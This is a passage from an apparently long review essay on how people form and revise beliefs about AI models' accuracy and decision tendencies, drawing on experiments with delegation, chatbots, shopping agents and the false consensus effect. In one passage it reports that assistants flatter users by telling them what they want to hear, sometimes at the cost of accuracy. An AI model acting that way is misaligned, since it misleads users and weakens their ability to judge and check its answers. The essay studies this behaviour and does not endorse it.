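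Some of these wrong choices were probably bad luck. Participants who met Morgan gave it about 14 of the 30 easy problems and gave people the other 16. With so few results, there is roughly a one in four chance that an AI with a 66% success rate will look at least as good as people with a 78% success rate. The mistake also cost only about 12 cents on average in the final decision. Luck doesn't explain why the two groups differed, but over-adoption after 60 decisions doesn't prove that someone can't learn.

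Experience may also have weakened projection. Before the training, people in the earlier sample who rated Morgan 10 points higher on easy problems also rated it about 4.5 points higher on hard ones. After the training, that difference was only 2.6 points, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure it shrank. With the black box, the link between ratings on easy and hard problems was weaker from the start and had almost disappeared by the end.

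### How a belief can be wrong and stable

In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014), Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo described how a learner can settle on a wrong belief. The learner considers a range of explanations, all wrong, and adopts the one that best fits the results so far. Acting on that explanation produces more results, but it still fits better than the alternatives, so the learner has no reason to change. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the example of a monopolist who assumes that demand changes in a straight line with price. If the relationship is curved, the monopolist can use more sales data to choose a better straight line but will never discover the curve.

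Dreyfuss and Raux apply this idea to delegation. Imagine a manager who knows that people solve 78% of easy problems and 23% of hard ones. The manager projects fully, so expects a more able AI to beat people on both sets and a less able one to lose on both. The real AI solves 66% of each, which doesn't match any level of ability on the manager's scale.

If the manager thinks in terms of the S-shaped curves of test theory, the best compromise is an ability level at which the AI would solve 90% of easy problems and 42% of hard ones. The average of 66% is right, but both individual figures are badly wrong. Both are also higher than the human rates, so the manager uses the AI for everything. More results will make the manager more confident in these estimates without improving them.

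Two managers with the same assumptions can also reach opposite conclusions about the same AI, depending on which problems they try it on first. If a manager tries it only on hard problems, its 66% success rate looks superb next to the human 23%. The manager then expects it to solve about 96% of easy problems and hands those over too. A manager who tries it only on easy problems sees that its 66% is poor next to the human 78%, expects it to solve only 14% of hard problems, and stops using it. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that someone who projects fully can't settle on using the AI for only the easy or only the hard problems, even when that would be best.

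Most participants in the 60-decision experiment didn't behave like this manager. More than half split the work correctly even with Morgan, and average beliefs ended at 71% and 70%, far from 90% and 42%. These results fit the theory if only some people project fully. The theory explains how a wrong belief could persist, but the experiment provides little evidence that most people's wrong beliefs persist.

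Wrong expectations persisted more in an earlier study, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023). People expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't, and they never fully developed a picture of the agent's particular strengths and weaknesses.

Dreyfuss and Raux leave open whether projection is irrational. Someone who learned about every task separately would avoid the manager's mistake but would need many more examples. Assuming a single scale of ability lets people learn quickly from a few results, and it works well when the tasks that are hard for people are also hard for the AI.

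### Results that users never see

A person can also hold a wrong belief because they never see the evidence against it. The manager who stops using the AI gets no more results from it, so even a very pessimistic belief can last indefinitely. An open-minded manager could correct this by occasionally giving the AI a task it seemed likely to fail. More trials would help a manager committed to a single scale of ability only if they changed the manager's compromise estimate of the AI's ability enough to make it look better than people.

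The 60-decision experiment may offer a small example of this, although it concerns beliefs about people. Participants learned only how their own pick had done. Those who met Morgan gave it most of the hard problems, so they saw people attempt only seven or eight of them. They finished the training believing that people solve 48% of hard problems, more than twice the true rate.

Biswas and colleagues found that, of everything they measured, people's beliefs about an assistant's accuracy best predicted whether they delegated to it. They warn that a few bad early results could therefore put users off delegating tasks that the assistant does well. Their participants couldn't get stuck this way because they saw the assistant's answer on every trial, even when they hadn't delegated. Users who do a task themselves normally don't see what the assistant would have answered. *The Scaling Paradox in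 Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also argues that repeated feedback can't fully remove misperceptions of what an AI can do.

A field experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux shows what might start such a cycle. They worked with ParentData.org, a website for parents whose chatbot, Dewey, responds to each question by picking from answers that people have checked. The answers are good, but Dewey sometimes picks one that belongs to a different question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is as useless as advice on the best brand of baby food, but the first mistake is understandable and the second is much stranger.

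The researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents five real conversations with Dewey. The first three answers were useful and the last two were useless. Some participants saw understandable mistakes in the last two answers, and others saw strange ones. Other parents had rated the two kinds of mistake as equally unhelpful. Strange mistakes reduced participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy 80% more than understandable ones did, and their trust 75% more.

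Participants then chose between a link to Dewey and a link to a list of parenting articles. After strange mistakes, 39% chose Dewey, compared with 49% after understandable ones. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% and 3.3% respectively used it, or about 6 and 15 people. These user counts are small, and the experiment used only five pairs of mistakes. It measured expected accuracy, trust and use, but not whether participants could predict Dewey's next answer. Still, anyone who left because of a strange mistake would not have seen the good answers that could have changed their mind.

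Dreyfuss and Raux treat the stronger reaction as a misjudgement, because Dewey doesn't measure similarity as people do and is highly accurate overall. But a strange mistake has the advantage that users notice it immediately. A parent could more easily overlook an understandable one, such as advice meant for a child of a slightly different age.

### What people infer from one answer to another

School mathematics is a single subject, and people may not use one scale of ability for everything. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of people's inferences across 79 kinds of task, from law and literature to logical puzzles. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate.

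For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates at all, so the researchers trained a small language model to find pairs that would change people's minds and showed participants more of those. The model could predict such changes from the text of the questions, which means that people generalise in consistent ways. For example, they might use performance in college physics to judge ability in elementary mathematics, but not in Japanese literature. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people see ability in mathematics as much more closely related to ability in physics than to ability in literature.

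Vafa and colleagues argue that these inferences can make a better model less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic. A second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user correctly concludes that the first model is good only for arithmetic, uses it only for that, and gets only correct answers. The same user sees the second model succeed at multivariable calculus, assumes it can do all mathematics, and uses it equally for all three subjects, so a third of its answers are wrong.

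The researchers then combined their model of people's inferences with the real answers of several language models. When the stakes were low, larger models did better on the questions people would choose to give them. When the stakes were high, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse, because people became overconfident in them after a few good answers. The decisions about where to use each model were simulated. The interactions were also short, so the study can't show whether longer use would have corrected the overconfidence.

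### Does this still hold for newer models?

Newer models have long since replaced the ones in these experiments, and current models solve school mathematics problems almost without error. The mismatch was already smaller in Dreyfuss and Raux's tests of GPT-4, which solved about 98% of the easiest problems and only a slightly smaller share of the harder ones. If a model never failed, a user who expected it to struggle with the problems people find hard would underestimate it only on those problems.

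But newer models still have uneven abilities in other areas. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) describes models that answer one question correctly but confidently get a nearly identical one wrong. Gans argues that such a model can be hard to use well even if it is very good on average, because users can't initially see where it is reliable. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) points out that a model may define metaphor correctly but fail to recognise examples. Anyone who judged the model's understanding from that definition, as they would a student's, would expect too much.

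A newer experiment also gives reason to doubt that mistakes on easy tasks discourage users much. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from written instructions. The tool failed one, three or five times, always on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

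People who saw more mistakes bid less, with averages of 27, 24 and 21 cents. Bids didn't differ significantly by where the mistakes fell, averaging 23 cents after mistakes on simple diagrams and 25 cents after mistakes on complex ones. But mistakes on simple diagrams did lower people's general expectations of AI slightly more, as measured by a questionnaire.

The two experiments' results may differ because participants had different chances to learn. In Dreyfuss and Raux's belief experiment, participants saw a single result and had to guess what it meant. Anthis and colleagues showed participants ten results in rough order of difficulty, so they could see where the tool failed without having to judge its overall ability. If so, a clear pattern of mistakes may be enough to correct a wrong expectation, even when the tool's mistakes are unlike a person's. In everyday use, people rarely see examples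 ordered by difficulty.

Anthis and colleagues also noticed that people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid about 9 cents less than everyone else after five mistakes on simple diagrams. Familiarity with AI may therefore reduce projection. But the researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and they measured how often people followed AI in the media, not how often they used it.

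### From accuracy to risk and fairness

The ability model can't apply directly to decision tendencies, because a gift or a bet has no level of difficulty and is neither a success nor a failure. But people might still place an AI model on a single scale, such as from cautious to bold. In the experiment by He and colleagues, GPT-4o staked less than people did in the smaller bet and more in the larger one. A user relying on such a scale might compromise by concluding that GPT-4o is about as bold as a person, which is wrong for both bets. Like the manager's belief, this one could survive many more examples of the same kind. Nobody appears to have tested whether users reason this way.

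The effect of unseen results should carry over more directly. Someone who thinks an assistant is too reckless to handle money won't let it place a bet, so they won't discover that it is cautious. Users who do delegate often see no sign that a choice was wrong for them. Whether a bet wins doesn't depend on how much the model stakes, and a user who lets a model share out money may never compare the amount it gives with what they would have given.

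In one respect, though, a decision tendency should be easier to learn than reliability. Users need many results to tell a success rate of 66% from one of 78%, but if a model usually repeats itself, a single stake can be enough to reveal its tendency, provided the user notices it.

A neutral presentation helped with accuracy, but it is less clear whether it would help here. The chatbot in He and colleagues' experiment had no human name like Morgan, and participants still expected it to choose much as people do. So removing a human name may not be enough to stop people from projecting human preferences onto a model.

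## Are a model's tendencies stable enough to learn?

A single choice reveals a decision tendency only if the model would usually make that choice again. Suppose a user watches a model choose between the same two options five times and takes the more frequent choice as its habit. If the model picks its usual option 95% of the time, the user will almost always identify it; at 60%, the user will identify it 68% of the time. The habit must also hold when the wording, the task or the version of the model changes, or the user will have learned little beyond how the model responds to one prompt.

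Experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured how consistent models' choices stay under such changes. Most did not ask users to predict these choices, so they show only what users could learn.

### Some tendencies are strong enough

In one version of Foster's matching game, a player earns $800 for matching the opponent on one action, $200 for matching on the other and $100 for a mismatch. The opponent earns more from a mismatch and can exploit any predictable habit, so in theory the player should pick each action half the time. Foster let six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, reason in writing before they chose. With prizes in these proportions, every model picked the action with the large prize in at least 95% of its replies. In the 2001 experiment from which Foster took the game, 96% of people picked that action too, so someone who expected these models to choose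 as the average person does would have been right.

Foster also tested whether an opponent could use such habits. He offered the models a random number generator, then simulated an opponent who studied half of each model's replies and played against the other half. Against four of the six models, this opponent earned between 4% and 14% more than it could have against ideal play. The opponent was a calculation and not a person, but its extra earnings show that past choices contained usable information about new ones.

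Generous sharing may be another stable tendency. Cook and colleagues tested open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and estimated that most avoided unequal splits even more strongly than people usually do in experiments. *LLM economicus?* (2024) found a similar tendency in older models using the ultimatum game, in which the receiving player can reject a proposed split. The models tended to offer more than they needed to, and did so more strongly than people. So expecting models to share generously would have helped a user predict their choices for some time, despite exceptions such as Gemini 1.5 Flash.

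The models Buchanan and Foster studied also made orderly investment choices. When one portfolio had both a higher expected return and less risk, all twelve models favoured it. If a model preferred the first of three portfolios to the second, and the second to the third, it preferred the first to the third in 86% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

Expecting a model to choose like a person works well for some decisions. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans to choose between pairs of life stories that differed in features such as income and longevity. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. This can happen even if the model has no information about the individual. If 70% of people prefer one life, a model that always picks it agrees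 with 70% of them, while two people chosen at random agree with each other 58% of the time.

A model can also be predictable without having a favourite option. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, had four models play 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 simple computer opponents, and compared 90,000 choices from each model with those of 411 people. An AI system then wrote short programs that predicted each player's next move better than standard theories of how people play. The strongest models won more often than people, and the programs that described them kept a more detailed record of the opponent's habits. A user looking for a favourite move would miss the consistent way these models adapt to their opponents.

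### The same bet in other words

Clear-cut decisions, such as choosing between a better and a worse portfolio, teach a user little about a model because any sensible chooser would make the same choice. A model's taste for risk shows only when a higher return comes with more risk, and in those decisions the presentation starts to matter. Buchanan and Foster gave seven open-weight models each pair of portfolios twice, reversing the order the second time. In 14% of the pairs that required such a trade-off, the model picked the same position both times, so its choice depended on the order rather than the content. When the two portfolios were worth about the same to the model, this happened in 42% of pairs.

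The researchers also reworded the question. In the standard prompt, the model had two options for its annual portfolio and was asked to "choose the portfolio you prefer". A second version presented the same figures in a compact list. A third used near-synonyms, so that the model was "comparing" two portfolios and had to "select" one. The table gives the estimates of β for each version, where a higher β means a more risk-averse model.

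| Model | Standard wording | Compact list | Near-synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |

Replacing the standard wording with near-synonyms can reverse the forecast of which portfolio Ministral prefers. For example, one portfolio might have an expected return of 2% and a standard deviation of 10, and another an expected return of 18% and a standard deviation of 45. Under the standard wording, the researchers' formula scores the safer portfolio 0.8 and the riskier one −8.7. With near-synonyms, the scores are 1.5 and 7.8.

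Buchanan and Foster also estimated how strongly a difference in score affects each model's choice. At a temperature of 1, and averaging over the two orders, their estimates imply that Ministral picks the safer portfolio about 72% of the time with the standard wording and 33% of the time with near-synonyms. A user who had seen only the standard wording would reasonably conclude that Ministral prefers safety. If that user then predicted the safer portfolio for the near-synonym version, they would be wrong about two times in three.

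Some models are more stable than this. Gemma 4's estimate stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050, and every estimate in the table is positive, so "somewhat cautious" was a fair description of nearly all the models under every wording. The estimates changed most for Ministral and Llama 3.1 (8B), which are small and had weak preferences. One extra percentage point of expected return raised Llama's score for an option by only 0.04 logits, compared with 1.5 for Gemma 4. Users therefore have the most trouble learning a model's tendencies when its preferences are weak.

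Gemma 4 was less steady in Foster's matching game. When the large prize was $400 and the model had to answer at once, it picked the action with that prize in all 240 replies to prompts that listed that action first and in none of the 240 replies to prompts that listed it second. Someone who had seen only the first kind of prompt would have reasonably but wrongly concluded that Gemma 4 picks the large prize. Either raising the prize to $800 or letting the model reason first made that conclusion mostly right.

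A model's tendencies can change, though, when it reasons before answering. Buchanan and Foster asked four of their models to explain their thinking before choosing a portfolio. The return and risk figures then affected all four models' choices more strongly, but Ministral's β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0065 while Gemma 2's rose from 0.0079 to 0.0097. The estimated effect of an option's position also grew in all four. A user who switches on a reasoning mode may have to relearn some of the model's tendencies.

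### Generous in one task, selfish in another

Changing the task can affect a model's decisions more than changing the wording. Models kept more for themselves when Cook and colleagues disguised a sharing decision as a currency exchange. Describing the decision in the third person also changed the split. One reason may be that models recognise famous experiments. Some referred in their written reasoning to the economics literature on the game they were playing, so their even splits may partly reflect text about such games in their training data. An ordinary request to divide a budget might not produce the same answer.

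A user might conclude that GPT-4o favours equality from one experiment, but not from another. In the experiment by He and colleagues, it gave away 49 of 100 tokens. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) asked people and models to propose allocations of resources. In a case where only one allocation was perfectly equitable, and it had no other advantage, people proposed it 32.6% of the time. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did. They favoured allocations that produced more value in total.

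Both results might come from a single rule that favors a higher total value and a more equal split. When a token is worth the same to everyone, the total is fixed, so the rule leads to an even split. GPT-4o also gave more than half when each gift doubled in value and less than half when each gift lost value, which fits this rule. But a user could discover the rule only by seeing tasks in which the total varies.

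*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) measured this problem directly. Three models, Gemma, Qwen and Muse, answered standard questions about sharing and the environment, then played three games with a partner. In one they could contribute to a common good, in another they had to contribute enough to avert a shared loss, and in the third they drew on a shared resource. The researchers estimated how much weight each model put on its own earnings, its partner's earnings, equality and the environment. They accounted separately for short-sighted planning and random slips, so that mistakes wouldn't count as preferences.

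On the standard questions, all three models weighted their partner's earnings about as much as their own. In the games, that weight was close to zero. The gap remained in the last round, when the models had no future moves to plan for, so poor planning can't explain all of it. Anyone who had learned about these models from simple questions about sharing would have expected far too much generosity in the games.

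Abels and colleagues fitted a statistical formula to a model's choices in one game, then used it without adjustment to predict the same model's choices in other games. In most comparisons, the formula's predictions were at least as accurate as a forecast that assumed the model would follow its instructions perfectly. The models had explicit instructions about what to value, and the formula was given the rules of each game. People might transfer less of what they learn from one game to the next. Still, the result suggests that some tendencies carry over, and that users learn more from watching a model handle competing goals than from asking it simple questions.

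### Updates can make old lessons wrong

Even a tendency that holds across wordings and tasks can change when a company replaces the model. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models as shopping agents in more than 80,000 trials. Each agent had two similar products open in separate tabs on a copy of an online store and had to put one in the cart. The researchers varied which page came first and sometimes added a persuasive message, such as a best-seller label or an endorsement by the review site Wirecutter. Thirty people made 1,500 choices between the same products.

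The table shows how much each feature changed a product's chance of selection, in percentage points.

| Chooser | Viewed first | Higher rating | Lower price | Persuasive message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8 | +2.9 | −0.9 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | −0.3 | +36.6 | +28.2 | +3.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | +7.7 | +43.2 | +32.4 | +30.0 |
| GPT-5 | +16.7 | +61.8 | +24.5 | +13.4 |
| People | +4.0 | +5.0 | +9.4 | +9.9 |

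GPT-4.1 Nano almost always bought the product it saw first, a habit that a user could have learned in a few purchases. That lesson would not have helped the user predict GPT-5 Nano, which chose mainly by rating and price. When the two products had equal ratings and prices, the lesson would have misled the user, because GPT-5 Nano then favoured the product it saw second, by 44 points. The change from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 was smaller. Both preferred higher ratings and lower prices, so a user who had learned these preferences from GPT-4.1 could still have predicted their direction in GPT-5. However, persuasive messages had less than half as much effect on GPT-5.

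Long experience with a model could even make its replacement harder to predict. Suppose a user has seen 100 choices by the old model and 10 by the new one, and averages them as though they came from one system. The old model's choices will have ten-elevenths of the weight in the estimate. A newcomer who had seen only the new model's 10 choices would predict it better. No study appears to have tracked users' predictions through an update, so it is unknown how quickly people discard what they learned about the old model.

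A developer can change such a tendency with little effort. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 (8B) further to give it a chosen level of risk aversion, which took less than an hour. With a target β of 0.0045, the trained model's choices on new portfolios gave an estimate of 0.0046, about half the original figure. The training also made the model much less sensitive to the order of the options. Developers could therefore use updates to make a model's tendencies easier to learn, if they then kept those tendencies fixed.

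The shopping experiment also suggests why users may misread an agent they have watched for months. Most of the agents roughly followed a simple rule of choosing the higher-rated product, or the cheaper one if the ratings were equal. When ratings were equal, a lower price made Llama 4 Maverick 93 points more likely to pick a product, compared with 30 points when ratings differed. Someone who can see both product pages should be able to learn this rule easily. But a user who delegates shopping usually sees only what the agent bought, and can't tell whether it chose the product for its price, its rating or a Wirecutter endorsement.

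### An assistant that echoes its user

A personalised assistant may choose differently for each user, so users may not all be predicting the same tendencies. Cherep and colleagues gave six of their agents a sentence about the user, for example that the user was on a tight budget or distrusted expert recommendations. When told that the user valued expert advice, the agents bought the expert-endorsed product almost every time and largely ignored price and ratings. The endorsement had almost no effect when they were told that the user distrusted experts.

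A bargain hunter who has told an assistant about a tight budget can therefore expect it to pick the cheaper product. Users who assume the assistant will choose as they would are right in this case, though perhaps only because it follows the preference they stated. If they would in fact pay a dollar more for a much better product, the assistant may still pick the cheaper one.

A small formula shows how much self-projection personalisation can justify. Suppose an assistant's choice equals

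*a* × (user's own choice) + (1 − *a*) × (model's default choice),

where *a* runs from 0 for an assistant that knows nothing about its user to 1 for a perfect copy. Let the default be to give a stranger 50 of 100 tokens, and let *a* be 0.5. For Mara, who would give 10 tokens herself, the assistant gives 30. For Tom, who would give 40, it gives 45. Their forecasts ought to differ by 15 tokens, so a self-projection slope of 0.5 would be exactly right. For the unpersonalised chatbot in the experiment by He and colleagues, the right slope was zero.

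When Mara uses the same model through an employer's account that holds no information about her, it gives 50 tokens. Her forecast of 30, which worked well at home, is now 20 too low. She would make a similar mistake in predicting what the model does for Tom. Her experience has taught her how the model behaves with her, and only part of that applies to the model elsewhere.

In practice *a* may be small for some decisions. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, giving an agent information about its user made it agree with that user only slightly more often. Instructions can also have a larger effect in one task than in another. Abels and colleagues told models to adopt 24 sets of priorities. Overall, the estimated priorities followed the intended ones closely, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 in the three games. But when the researchers told models to care only about the environment, the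 estimated weight on the environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.99 in the game about averting a shared loss and 0.42 in the game about a shared resource. A user who checked that the instruction worked in the first game would have overestimated its effect in the second.

An assistant can also flatter a user by agreeing in conversation, yet choose differently from that user when it makes a decision. Sharma and colleagues, whose research Cook and colleagues review, found that five leading assistants consistently tended to tell users what they wanted to hear, which sometimes made the answers less accurate. An assistant asked what it would do may therefore repeat the user's own opinion. If a cautious user says that gambling is foolish and the assistant agrees, the user has learned little about how much the assistant would stake.

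People also rated an assistant as more trustworthy and competent when it shared their opinion in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026). In the study, 1,000 people spent three to five minutes discussing a topic such as space exploration with a version of GPT-5 that was randomly instructed to argue for or against a position. Participants did not have to predict the assistant's choices, but their ratings suggest how flattery could sustain self-projection, because a user who trusts an agreeable assistant has less reason to check what it does.

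An experiment could ask regular users to forecast an assistant's choices twice, once in their own account and once in a new account with no information about them. Users who understood personalisation would expect the choices to reflect their tastes in the first account but not the second. The difference between the two forecasts would show whether users had learned how the model chooses or only how it responds to them. Nobody appears to have run this test.

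## Do people learn to predict each other with time?

People have far more practice predicting each other than predicting AI models, and psychologists have studied these predictions about other people for decades. In 1931, Katz and Allport noticed that students who admitted to more cheating expected more cheating from other students. This research covers people's choices, tastes and opinions, and none of it involves AI models, but it helps show which kinds of experience weaken self-projection onto other people.

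### The false consensus effect

In *The “False Consensus Effect”*, Ross, Greene and House (1977) asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that said either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". The 48 who agreed estimated that 62% of their peers would agree, while those who refused estimated 33%.

The same pattern appeared when another 80 students described themselves on 34 points, such as whether they were shy or preferred brown bread to white. On 32 of these, students who put themselves in a category thought it was more common than other students did. Ross and colleagues named this the false consensus effect. The effect is a difference between two groups' estimates, so people can show it without thinking they are in the majority. For example, a tightrope walker may know that few people walk tightropes but still think the hobby is more common than other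 people do.

Students who had refused to wear the board also drew much stronger conclusions about the personality of someone who agreed than about someone who refused, while those who had agreed drew about equally strong conclusions about both. People may therefore learn less from watching a choice they would have made themselves, because it seems to need no explanation.

Early researchers considered the effect irrational because two groups that give different estimates of the same percentage can't both be right, and because one person's choice is a tiny sample. The psychologist Robyn Dawes objected in 1989 that even a tiny sample provides some evidence.

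### One's own choice as evidence

By definition, most people are in the majority more often than not. Someone who knows nothing else about a group they belong to should therefore treat their own choice as a clue to what the group does. Dawes (1999) complained that even some professional psychologists overlook this. They accept that knowing how common a behaviour is helps predict what one person will do, but miss that one person's behaviour also helps predict how common it is.

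Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, explain Dawes's calculation with an urn of 100 chips, each red or blue, where every mixture is equally likely. Before any draw, the best estimate is that half the chips are blue. If the first chip drawn is blue, an all-red urn becomes impossible and mostly blue urns become more likely. For example, the probability that exactly 80 chips are blue rises from 0.99% to 1.58%. Averaging over all the mixtures, the best estimate of the blue share rises to 67%. After *k* blue chips in *n* draws, it is approximately

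(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

A person's own choice is evidence about what their peers would choose, like the first chip. Someone who would wear the sandwich board should estimate that 2/3 of their peers would, and someone who would refuse should estimate 1/3. Neither has made a mistake, even though their estimates differ by 33 percentage points, slightly more than the 29-point gap in the Stanford experiment.

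The gap should shrink as both people learn about others. Suppose they see the same ten students decide, and six agree to wear the board. Counting their own choice, the person who would wear it has seven agreements in eleven observations and should estimate 8/13, or 62%. The person who would refuse has six in eleven and should estimate 7/13, or 54%. The gap is 1/13, or about 8 points, however the ten students split. After *n* other people it is 1/(*n* + 3). If the two also tell each other what they would do, the gap should disappear, because they then have the same information.

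These figures assume that people start out knowing nothing. The Beta-Binomial model that Biswas and colleagues used represents this starting belief as one imagined success and one imagined failure. If a student's knowledge of campus life is equivalent to ten past cases instead of two, their own choice should create a gap of only 1/11, or 9 points. So a 29-point gap is reasonable for a request as unusual as the sandwich board, but too large for a habit that students see every day.

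By Dawes's argument, a researcher who claims bias has to show that people give their own choice more weight than it deserves, because a correlation between people's own choices and their forecasts isn't enough. One way is to give people information about others and check whether the correlation disappears.

### Warnings and feedback did not remove it

Krueger and Clement ran three such tests and concluded that the bias is "ineradicable". In the first, 122 students at Brown University said whether they agreed with 40 statements from a personality questionnaire, such as "I like poetry", and then estimated what percentage of people in general would agree. One group first read a warning that people's own answers distort such estimates. A second group saw the true percentage after each estimate, and a third got both the warning and the feedback.

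On each of the 40 statements, students who agreed with it gave a higher average estimate than students who disagreed. The gap averaged about 13 points without help, 12 with the warning, 11 with feedback and 9 with both, and the differences between these gaps were small enough to be due to chance.

Most students in every group overestimated agreement more on statements they agreed with themselves. Someone who gave their own answers the right weight would not do this, and neither the warning nor the feedback weakened the pattern. Students with typical opinions had better reason to project their opinions onto others, but they did so no more than students with unusual ones.

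Feedback did reduce the average error, from about 22 points to about 19, because students learned to avoid extreme estimates. They had little chance to learn more, since each true percentage was for a statement they had already finished with and gave no clue about the next. The experiment therefore shows that people don't easily learn a general lesson about how far to rely on themselves as a guide to others, but not what they would do with information about the specific choice they were predicting.

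The second experiment gave students a little of that information. Ninety-seven students estimated how many people would agree that "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly". The average estimate was 66% among students who agreed with the statement themselves and 45% among those who disagreed. All the students also saw the answer of one other student, supposedly picked at random, and guessed what that student would estimate. They correctly expected the other student to project their own answer onto others. But when they gave their estimates again, their own answer still influenced them more than twice as much as the other student's. A student who agreed and saw someone disagree had the same information as a student who disagreed and saw someone agree, so their estimates should have matched. Instead, the first group averaged 59% and the second 47%.

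In the third experiment, 222 students read about the sandwich-board study and imagined meeting first one, then three, then twenty participants who had all agreed to wear the board. By the end, students who would have agreed themselves estimated that 67% of participants had agreed, and those who would have refused estimated 52%, a gap of 15 points, down from 20. Both estimates should have been above 90%, with a gap of 4 or 5 points.

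A comparison group of 97 students did the same task with coloured chips. After imagining drawing one blue chip, three-quarters of them still estimated that half the urn was blue. People seem to rely heavily on a sample of one when it is themselves, but ignore it when it is a chip. This is the best evidence against the idea that projection comes from sound statistical reasoning.

The evidence from the twenty strangers who all agreed to wear the sandwich board is less convincing. No participant saw these people decide, and a student who would be mortified to wear the board may not have believed that all twenty agreed.

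### Plain information did

*The False Consensus Effect Disappears if Representative Information and Monetary Incentives Are Given* (Engelmann and Strobel, 2001) found nearly the opposite with real choices and real money. Groups of sixteen people made simple choices, such as whether to take their payment now or a month later with 10% interest. In half the rounds, they then saw what four randomly chosen members had picked and estimated the choices of the other eleven. People gave their own choice less weight than the choices they saw, so they projected too little.

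*The False Consensus Effect* (Engelmann and Strobel, 2004) reports a follow-up experiment that shows how much depends on the way people get the information. In the experiment, 128 students in Bonn played in groups of four, starting with 10 euros each. Any member could call for a lottery, which took 2 euros from everyone in the group and gave 10 euros to one member at random. Each student then estimated how many of the twelve people in three other groups had called for a lottery, and earned 15 euros for an exact answer.

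Some students learned how many lotteries their group had called. Others learned only how much money they now had, but they could work out the number of lotteries from that. A player could end with 8 or 18 euros after one lottery, and with 6, 16 or 26 after two, so anyone with 16 euros could tell that the group had called two.

In either case, all four members of a group had the same information, so their estimates should not have depended on their own choices. Among students who had the count, those who had called a lottery gave lower estimates than their partners in most groups. Among students who had only the payoff, those who had called a lottery gave higher estimates than their partners in all ten groups where members had chosen differently. The students with only the payoff also spent less time on their estimates, which suggests that most never thought of working out the count.

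The table compares, in percentage points, the gaps in these experiments with the gaps that Dawes's formula allows. A positive gap means that people who chose an option, or agreed with a statement, thought it was more common than other people did. The lottery figures are averages over the groups whose members had chosen differently.

| What people knew besides their own choice | Gap allowed | Gap found |
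|---|---|---|
| Nothing, real sandwich board (Ross and colleagues) | 33 | 29 |
| Nothing, imagined sandwich board (Krueger and Clement) | 33 | 20 |
| Twenty others who agreed, imagined sandwich board (Krueger and Clement) | 4 | 15 |
| One other person's opposite answer (Krueger and Clement) | 0 | 12 |
| Nothing, lottery (Engelmann and Strobel) | 33 | 32 |
| Own payoff, lottery (Engelmann and Strobel) | 0 | 31 |
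| Number of lotteries in the group (Engelmann and Strobel) | 0 | −12 |

Students who saw only their payoff behaved almost exactly as if they had learned nothing. Having money at stake didn't help them, and it didn't remove the gap among students who had to estimate before getting any information. Plain information closed the gap, even for students who had already committed to an estimate. Everyone in that group whose first estimate was wrong revised it in the right direction.

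Prominence can't be the whole explanation, because Krueger and Clement also displayed the other student's answer plainly and found that people underused it. Their students judged a statement about their own feelings, had no reward for accuracy, and saw only one other person. Any of these differences could matter. Still, the Bonn results give some reason to hope that users can learn to predict a model when they see what it chooses, and less reason when they have to infer its choices. A user who sees only an account balance after an assistant has placed several bets is in much the same position as the students who saw only their payoff.

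Removing projection also didn't make the Bonn students more accurate. Ten of the 48 who saw only their payoff estimated the number of lotteries exactly, compared with six of the 48 who saw the count. The second group apparently relied too much on what three other people had done.

### More practice at a task can make forecasts worse

People can also gain experience by being in the other person's position. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023), in *Failures in Forecasting*, had people do a tedious task and then say how much more of it they would do for extra pay. Some workers answered after five rounds, when they were fairly fresh, and others after twenty, when they were tired. A separate group did the same task and predicted the workers' answers, with a reward for accuracy.

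People predicted well on average when they were as tired as the workers they were predicting. But fresh people overestimated how much tired workers would do by about 50%, and tired people underestimated what fresh workers would do by about 21%. Roughly half of the overestimate came from fresh people not knowing how unpleasant the task would become, and the rest came from projecting their own energy onto the workers.

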